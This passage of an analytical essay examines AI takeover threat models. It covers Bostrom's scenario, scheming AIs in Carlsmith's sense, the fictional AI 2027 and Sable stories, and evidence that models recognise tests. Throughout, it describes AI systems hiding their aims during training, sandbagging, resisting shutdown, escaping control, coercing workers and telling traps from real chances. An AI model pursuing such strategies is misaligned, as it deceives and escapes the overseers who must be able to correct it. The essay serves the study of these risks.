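| 90% | More than 99.9% | 13 |

If each round lasts a month, an AI with a 90% chance of winning each one finishes in about a year, while one with a 51% chance needs about eight years. Even a 60% chance almost guarantees control, but the AI has to keep that advantage through four years of opposition from people who now know what it is doing.

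A mistake is less likely to be fatal during overt implementation than while the AI is hiding, because the AI no longer has a secret to lose and can recover from a setback. It therefore needs to be consistently better than its opponents, but not nearly perfect. This still requires sustained agency, particularly in strategic modeling, because the AI must keep predicting how governments, companies, workers and other AIs will react.

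Suppose an AI threatens to shut down hospitals unless the engineers at a power station keep working. Some engineers might obey, others might resign, and one might sabotage the generators. The AI needs to predict how they will react, and the threat itself may change their reaction. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, argues that an AI that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating people. An AI that depended on people's work for years would therefore need to understand what they considered fair, even if it did not care about fairness.

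People can also change the rules of the contest. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that acquired much of the world's wealth by trading. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader gain that much power, and people would go back to buying shares in person with signed paperwork. Such a change might not matter to an AI with an overwhelming advantage, but one with a narrow lead would have to anticipate it or risk losing years of work in a day.

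Goal persistence is harder to assess in a contest because unshakable goals could be a disadvantage. Rivals may refuse to make deals with an AI that would break its promises whenever this served its goals. Bostrom suggests that an AI might solve this problem by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others verify the change. An AI that did this to end a contest might get most of what it originally wanted, but it would have become a somewhat different agent, and it might later keep a promise that it would once have broken.

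| Measure | Sudden strike with a large lead | Long contest with a narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | Beyond the preparation and the strike, to what control is for | Beyond several years of conflict, to what control is for |
| Goal persistence | Low during the strike itself | High for years, though compromise may require some change |
| Strategic modeling of humans | Choosing an accomplice and predicting whether anyone can respond in time | Predicting the reactions of many people and organizations, again and again |
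| Pattern of demand | Concentrated | Sustained |

### What the AI needs after it has won

After its victory, Bostrom's AI spreads through space for billions of years, which would require extreme persistence. He suggests that the AI could protect its aims by using error-correcting codes and by checking each self-copying spacecraft's software several times before running it. If independent checks each missed one error in a thousand, three checks together would miss one in a billion. Checks that tended to miss the same errors would let many more through.

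People could lose control of their future without any of this. If the strike killed everyone, a change in the AI's aim a week later would not help them. If people survived, a change would help them only if the new aim led the AI to give back control, or to stop defending it while they could still take it. Most possible new aims would still give the AI a reason to keep its power.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only the highest possible reward signal. After taking control, it could set the signal to its maximum and lose interest in every task people had given it. But it would still have reason to protect its hardware and gather resources, since someone might otherwise turn off the signal.

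How long the AI must keep its aim after the takeover therefore depends on which outcome one is worried about. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips has to keep that aim for as long as the work lasts. To leave people permanently without power, it may only have to keep its aim until they can no longer recover. That point could come minutes after a successful strike, or many years later if survivors kept resisting.

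Losing the aim could also be dangerous. If an AI took control of the world's electricity supply and then stopped pursuing any goal, people might go without electricity for weeks before they got the power stations back. A failed AI ruler could do enormous damage, as a collapsing government can.

### Does greater intelligence bring a decisive advantage?

The fast strike assumes that a superintelligence would have a huge technological lead. Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates what intelligence can achieve, treating it as something close to "virtual omnipotence". He doubts that an AI could easily outsmart eight billion people who objected to being enslaved or killed. He also argues that thinking faster only saves time, since a machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do if its users are willing to wait ten times as long.

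The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, objects that Bostrom claims much less than omnipotence. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there are many things humans can't do. The reply also argues that a fast AI would be dangerous precisely because it saves time. If a group of AI scientists thought a million times as fast as people, it could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

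Speed matters much more in a contest than in ordinary research. A chess player who needs ten times as long as her opponent to find the same moves will lose on time. MIRI concedes, however, that some discoveries might require slow physical work, such as building a giant particle accelerator. That would make the AI easier for people to monitor. The million-fold figure is also a physical possibility, not a forecast for any particular system.

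Davis also proposes that every computer that might try to preserve itself contain an off switch it can't reach, and that ordinary, well-understood programs run power grids and nuclear weapons. These defenses could turn a quick strike into a long contest, because an AI that couldn't control the grid would have to deal with the people who did.

The off switch works only on machines that have one, and only if someone has a reason to use it. An AI that behaved well until it had copied itself elsewhere could give no one a reason to use the switch until its copies were running on machines without one. If an AI thought a million times as fast as a person, it would have almost four months of thinking time in the ten seconds a guard took to reach a switch. But the extra time would help only if the AI also had some way of acting within those ten seconds. Davis admits that a foolish or malicious person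 might build a superintelligence that controlled its own switch.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a different objection. He provisionally accepts that a sufficiently large lead in intelligence would bring world domination, but doubts that an AI could get such a lead by modifying itself. He concentrates on prediction, which is part of hacking, persuading people and almost everything else the AI would have to do. An AI can predict better if it calculates more accurately or quickly, starts with better assumptions or gets better data. But accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, and no agent can choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve past these limits, the AI has to get more hardware or data from the world around it.

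He also changes the growth equation that Bostrom uses, so that improvements become harder as intelligence rises:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + k)

where the top of the fraction represents the effort put into improvement and the bottom represents the system's resistance to it. As I becomes large, the growth rate approaches a/c, so intelligence rises at a roughly constant speed instead of exploding. This would have a large effect on the takeover. If two projects each gained 2 units of intelligence a year and one was a year ahead, it would have a 25% lead when it reached 10 units but only a 2% lead when it reached 100. Its advantage would shrink just as its AI became able to use it, which would make a long contest more likely than a quick strike.

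Benthall describes his argument as not decisive. Its main weakness is that an AI could improve by means other than self-modification, such as renting more computers or collecting data from millions of users, and its developers would probably want it to do both. The theoretical limits on calculation may also be far above what current systems can do. In Eth and Davidson's model, growth could accelerate even as improvements became harder, if research effort grew fast enough.

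His point about data seems stronger when applied to the decision to strike. An AI can practice programming millions of times, but nobody has recorded a successful or failed AI takeover. It could study coups, wars and cyberattacks, or run simulations, but these might leave out the one reaction that mattered. Small trials would provide better evidence, but they could expose the plan. An AI with an enormous lead could probably win anyway, but one with a moderate lead might have to decide whether it was strong enough with very little evidence.

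Carlsmith also questions whether the first superintelligence would have an enormous lead. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist in the same project and in rival ones. They could strengthen computer security, look for flaws in the systems that monitor the new AI and help supervise it. He is unsure how much advantage one superintelligence would have over many fast copies of an AI only somewhat better than people. Still, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely quickly.

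The weaker AIs might not protect people, though. They could cooperate with the new system, or each could stop following instructions for its own reasons. An AI with a narrow lead would then have to predict what the other AIs wanted as well as how people would react, and it might find the AIs easier to win over than the people.

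## Later scenarios in which the AI must hide before it is superintelligent

Bostrom's AI starts to hide after its intelligence explosion, when it is far more capable than the people it deceives. Companies today train and test their models throughout development, long before a model could do much research by itself. If training gives a model an aim that its developers don't want, it may have to hide that aim while they can still inspect, retrain or delete the model. It would then have to do the hardest part of the takeover story when it may be no cleverer than the people checking it.

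Suppose an AI must get through 1,000 steps at which people could discover its aim, and half of its slips are fatal. The survival formula then gives a superintelligence that slips once in 100,000 steps a 99.5% chance of getting through, and a weaker system that slips once in 200 steps about an 8% chance.

The weaker system has one advantage. While it is in training, it may not have to do anything except behave well.

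### Scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an AI that performs well in training might be doing so to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer and gives three prerequisites for scheming:

- The model understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards. This is called situational awareness.
- It cares about what happens after the training episode is over.
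- It believes that it, or other AIs, will get more power later if it earns a high reward now.

An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to care about results. If training rewards a model according to whether its program still works a month later, the episode lasts a month, even if the model wrote the program in ten minutes. What happens after that month doesn't affect the reward. A developer can't shorten the episode by calling each conversation an episode, because its length depends on which consequences affect training.

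A model with a beyond-episode goal therefore plans over a longer period than the one training rewards. At first, training works against such goals. A model that neglects today's task to prepare for next year earns less reward, and training changes it. But once the model has situational awareness, it may conclude that doing today's task well is the best way to achieve its goal for next year. Its behavior then earns full reward, so training no longer works against the goal.

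Very different long-term goals could give a model the same reason to do well in training, whether it wanted to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Only a few goals that end with the episode would lead to top performance in training. This difference is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for concern. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that was somewhat more capable than humans and trained with standard methods on varied long tasks. He said the number came from his gut.

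Developers may also create beyond-episode goals on purpose. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year to grade each attempt, so it might reward plans that its staff expect to be profitable. If this works, the model cares about a result that comes after the episode ends. The staff may be unable to tell whether its goal is profit within the law or profit by any means, since either goal could produce the same plan today.

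### What scheming demands of an AI

A schemer must plan beyond the current episode, to a time when some AI can escape or take over, which may be several models later. Carlsmith imagines a case where GPT-6 is too weak to take over but GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 would then have to influence the values of GPT-7, which would influence those of GPT-8.

Goal persistence is harder, because training keeps changing the model while it waits. Carlsmith compares this to stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts your brain to make you a better bricklayer. By the end, you might care more about bricks than about the charity.

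Carlsmith credits another problem to the researcher Katja Grace. Once a model is scheming, the content of its goal no longer affects how it behaves in training. A model that wanted paperclips could drift into wanting staples without losing any reward, so nothing in training would hold the original goal in place. It would still be a schemer afterward, but a model that expected the drift would have less reason to scheme, since any power it gained might serve a goal it did not share.

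Scheming needs less persistence if AIs tend to have similar values anyway, or if they cooperate. Carlsmith expects the values of GPT-6 and GPT-8 to be much closer to each other than to any particular person's. GPT-6 might then be content to help GPT-8 take over, even if its own exact goal did not survive.

To earn high rewards, a schemer has to know what its developers want, but so does an honest model. Telling a real opportunity to escape from a trap takes more strategic modeling. If developers stage 100 fake opportunities and an AI has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each one for real, it has an 87% chance of falling for at least one. If a superintelligence's chance of error were 1 in 10,000 each time, it would have a 1% chance of falling for at least one. An AI could avoid every trap by never trying to escape, but then it would also miss any real opportunity.

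| Measure | Scheming in training | Bostrom's covert preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | Until some AI can take over, perhaps several models later | To the end of a takeover that the AI expects to carry out itself |
| Goal persistence | Very high: training keeps changing the AI | High, but the AI has finished its main redesign and can protect its aim better |
| Strategic modeling of humans | Moderate while good work is enough, very high when the AI must tell an opportunity from a trap | High, since the AI must deal with programmers, gatekeepers and helpers |
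| Ability available | Possibly no more than human | Far beyond human |

Carlsmith also thinks there is a case that scheming requires more consistent goal-directedness than the training tasks do. A helpful assistant can rely on habits and rules of thumb for much of its work, but a schemer's good behavior has to depend on a calculation about power, and it must be ready to stop behaving well when the calculation changes. His example is AlphaStar, an AI that adapts flexibly to win at the video game StarCraft but would have to be much more goal-directed to be winning as part of a long-term plan.

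### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that hides before it is superintelligent. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research with a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. In autumn 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on. The events below are from the race ending.

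| Date in the story | What happens | Bostrom's stage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, and 200,000 copies speed up progress in algorithms fourfold | Recursive self-improvement, with people directing it |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any person, hides that its aims differ from the company's | Covert preparation begins before self-improvement is finished |
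| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives hears the evidence against Agent-4 | Covert preparation |
| December 2027 | AI reaches superintelligence, and Agent-5 wins the trust of senior officials | Self-improvement and covert preparation together |
| 2028 and 2029 | Agent-5 and a Chinese AI reach a deal, and a shared successor, Consensus-1, replaces them | Covert preparation |
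| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Overt implementation |

At first, the long-term plan comes from people, who want to automate AI research and stay ahead of China. Agent-3 is dishonest in some ways, but it doesn't scheme against OpenBrain and mostly just does its job. The plan to deceive OpenBrain begins with Agent-4, whose copies hold it collectively. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time. The collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, much as a company can have a ten-year strategy even if few of its employees expect to stay that long.

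Agent-4 plans to design Agent-5 so that it shares Agent-4's aims. Since OpenBrain has already assigned Agent-4 to design Agent-5, it can work on the plan without escaping or gathering resources. It also does most of its other tasks as instructed.

Even so, Agent-4 has many chances to reveal its aim by mistake. The story has 300,000 copies of it thinking at about 50 times human speed, so in four weeks of hiding they would do more than a million years of work at human speed. If they revealed their aim only once per thousand years of work, they would do so more than a thousand times.

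Agent-4 does get caught. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been holding back. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the tools are known for false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

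People decide the outcome at this point in the story. In the race ending, the committee concludes that things are probably fine, and OpenBrain goes on to Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Agent-4 has already been noticed, so its plan can continue only if the committee hesitates.

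In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps gaining influence instead, which is consistent with the timing rule. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which people could have kept control, more than two years before the attack.

Designing its successor requires more of Agent-4 than any other step in the story. Agent-4 succeeds in making Agent-5 share its aims, although OpenBrain's researchers failed to make Agent-4 share theirs. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a difficult technical problem and simply assume that Agent-4 can solve it. The aims then have to survive the merger with the Chinese AI. In 2035, the Earth's surface still fits Agent-4's idea of a utopia, full of laboratories and data centers.

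Agent-4's secrecy also depends on people being unable to read its reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if AIs still reasoned mostly in honest English at this point, their unwanted aims would be much easier to notice, and the story would be more optimistic. They describe their account of Agent-4's goals as speculation.

### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on a huge number of processors to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. During the run, Sable works out that it wants things its makers do not, and that further training could change what it wants. It hides these conclusions, and later gets a copy of itself out of the company's control. It gathers money and human helpers but puts off redesigning itself, because it cannot yet be sure a smarter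 version would share its aims.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, describes how the AI next releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. In this story, covert preparation comes early and the large jump in intelligence comes near the end, so Bostrom's second and third stages happen largely in reverse order.

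Sable comes up with the long-term plan itself, since Galvanic asks it only to do mathematics and no earlier AI gives it a goal. It therefore has to plan very far ahead from the first night. The Argument objects that the book assumes, with almost no justification, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. If an AI could be superb at answering questions and want nothing beyond that, Sable's story would end when it had solved the mathematical problems.

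The outcome depends on three moments: the training after the overnight run, which could change Sable's aim; the escape, which somebody could notice; and the redesign, which could produce a successor with a different aim. Each requires a lot of agency, but only for a short time.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would unfold this way. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they distinguish "hard calls" about the route from "easy calls" about where it ends. You can easily predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, but not how each molecule will move.

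In a passage Adler quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the main difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it could do both, so any method of controlling it has to work the first time. An AI like Sable has the opposite problem, since its aim has to survive the whole period in which people can still change it.

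People might catch the AI and switch it off while it still has to hide. Adler replies that the detection method would then have to work on the first try that mattered, though he is a little torn about this argument. The reply seems overstated for an AI that hides for a long time. Overseers who caught only one slip in twenty would still have about a 95% chance of catching an AI that made 60 independent slips. The reply is more convincing for Sable, which goes from harmless to dangerous in one night and may make very few slips.

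| | Bostrom | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI when hiding begins | Strongly superintelligent | Better than any person at AI research | Not yet superintelligent |
| Who supplies the long-term plan | People, then one AI | People, then the Agent-4 collective and its successors | Sable |
| Decisive moments | The escape and the choice of when to strike | The committee's decision and the design of Agent-5 | The training after the overnight run, the escape and the redesign |

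### Noticing a test

Agent-4 recognizes tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. Real models also notice tests, though the evidence doesn't show that they use this ability to protect a secret aim.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consider written principles against scheming before acting. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

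The models' written reasoning often showed that they thought they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this belief made the models take fewer covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A model's ability to recognize tests could greatly lower the rate of covert action they measure. If a model acted covertly in 13% of cases when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did, tests that it recognized 90% of the time would show a rate of only 1.3%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the problem persists in newer models.

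Noticing a test takes much less agency than scheming does. A driver who slows down for a speed camera needs to recognize the camera and know what it is for, but she doesn't need a long-term plan. Similarly, a model may recognize that a moral dilemma looks like a test question and give the answer that such questions usually reward. It needs no goal beyond giving that answer, and another copy can do the same without sharing any goal with it.

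A schemer would also have to care about something that happens later, and do so consistently from one conversation to the next. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from models that want reward within the episode for its own sake. Both would try to look good on a test they recognized, but he expects them to respond differently to honest tests, in which developers openly say what they will reward. If developers promised a model a high score for revealing how it would misuse power, one that wanted only the score should tell them, while a schemer would have a reason to keep quiet.

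### Is early hiding too hard for a weak system?

The natural objection to these scenarios is Goertzel's "sordid stumble," in which a weak AI tries to deceive people and does it badly. The Argument's review describes young children who lie about what the other parent said without realizing that parents can text each other, and who are astonished when a parent sees glue on their hands and works out that they spilled the superglue. The reviewer uses this example to argue that people could not trick a superintelligence, but it applies equally to an AI that knows less than its developers about how they investigate.

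Like Goertzel, Carlsmith argues that deception uses up computing power. He suggests that developers could make this a bigger disadvantage for scheming models by giving models less time or requiring them to reason in a form people can read. One common argument for expecting schemers is that many goals lead to scheming, so training can find simpler ones among them. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra computation probably outweighs this advantage, but he allows that it might be too small to matter.

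A schemer's real motives might also hurt its performance. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. A colleague with the same abilities who enjoys the work will probably do it better, because pity and disgust distract the animal lover. An AI whose values and skills were mixed in this way might do its tasks worse than an honest one, and training would penalize it for that.

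One reply is that the AI may not need to be good at deceiving people, because training could make its aims look convincingly good without the AI planning it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 fabricates data less often as its training goes on, and its makers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could turn a model into a schemer directly. By the time a model understands its situation, it may be pursuing a goal that earns good but not perfect rewards. Training might then give it a long-term goal that motivates it to do well, if that is the smallest change that would raise its reward.

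However, training works by tiny adjustments, and each one has to improve the reward. A model halfway to scheming might do no better than before, so training might never complete the change. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but isn't confident enough in it to rule the change out. People made similar arguments that eyes could not have evolved, and those arguments were wrong.

Selection can explain only part of a takeover. It could give an AI years of good behavior without any planning, which would remove most of the sustained effort that makes covert preparation so difficult. But no training process rewards an AI for recognizing the right moment to stop cooperating and then taking over successfully. For that, the AI would need its own aim and an accurate judgment of its chances. Limiting a model's time and reading its reasoning could expose this kind of calculation, but would do much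 less to reveal a habit that does not depend on it.
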